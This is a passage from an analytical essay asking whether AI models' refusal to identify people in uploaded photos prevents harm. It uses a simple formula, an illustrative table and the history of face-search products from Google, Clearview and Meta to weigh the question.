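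p + (1 − p) × s × q

If it always refuses, the share is s × q. The difference, multiplied by the number of users, gives the number of names that the refusal prevents:

A × p × (1 − s × q)

The objection depends on s and q both being close to one, in which case refusal prevents almost nothing. The table uses invented figures for 100,000 requests and a search engine that succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

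| Assistant | Names prevented if 10% of users go elsewhere | Names prevented if 90% go elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Names 1% of private people, from memory | 920 | 280 |
| Names 80% of private people, from a large gallery | 73,600 | 22,400 |

Even if nine users in ten go elsewhere, the refusal still prevents more than a quarter of the names the assistant would have given. The assistant's ability to identify people makes a much bigger difference. A model that names people only from memory can probably name few private individuals, as the results of Shahariar and colleagues suggest, so its refusal protects few of them. If a provider connected the same assistant to millions of social media profiles, the refusal would matter about 80 times as much.

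The formula assigns the same danger to every name, which favours the defenders of refusal. A man who will pay €32.90 to find a woman is probably more likely to turn up at her door than one who asks an assistant on a whim, so refusal may mostly stop people who would have done nothing with the name. But when an assistant has a billion users, a great many people ask on a whim, and some of them would send an unwelcome message or post the name under a mocking video.

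Nobody appears to have published an estimate of s. A provider could get a rough one by surveying users its assistant refused, though a stalker is unlikely to answer honestly. It could also count how often refused users return to the same conversation with a name. This count would miss users who found the name and had no further questions, and include some who had asked a friend.

Refusing to name a senator in a photo prevents harm mainly in settings like the clinic. There, it would stop some idly curious users from identifying her, but a political opponent or a gossip reporter would recognise her without software.

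Defenders of refusal also argue that a widely used assistant shapes what people consider normal. If the assistant on everyone's phone named strangers, people might stop seeing anything wrong with looking up a fellow passenger, and other companies would find it easier to sell the same feature. There is some evidence for the second effect. When Meta explained its interest in Name Tag, it mentioned that "some products already exist in the market", and each new product lets the next company say the same.

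Restraint by the largest companies may have delayed public face search, but it did not prevent it. Google's then chairman, Eric Schmidt, said in 2011 that the company had built face recognition technology and withheld it. Clearview's founder started work around 2017 and had a product within a few years. Understanding AI concludes that only legislation can prevent public face search. The settlement that closed Clearview to individual customers rested on an Illinois law.

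Public objections seem to influence companies. In April 2026, 75 organisations signed a letter calling Meta's Name Tag "a red line society must not cross". A Meta planning memo from the year before had proposed launching it when such groups would be busy with other concerns, so the company evidently expected their opposition to matter. Google now forbids face recognition in apps for its glasses, though it is unclear from its documentation whether the software would stop an app that broke the rule. None of this shows that a chatbot's refusal to name people in uploaded photographs changes how anyone behaves on a train, and Meta's troubles may have influenced Google's ban more than any example set by ChatGPT or Claude.
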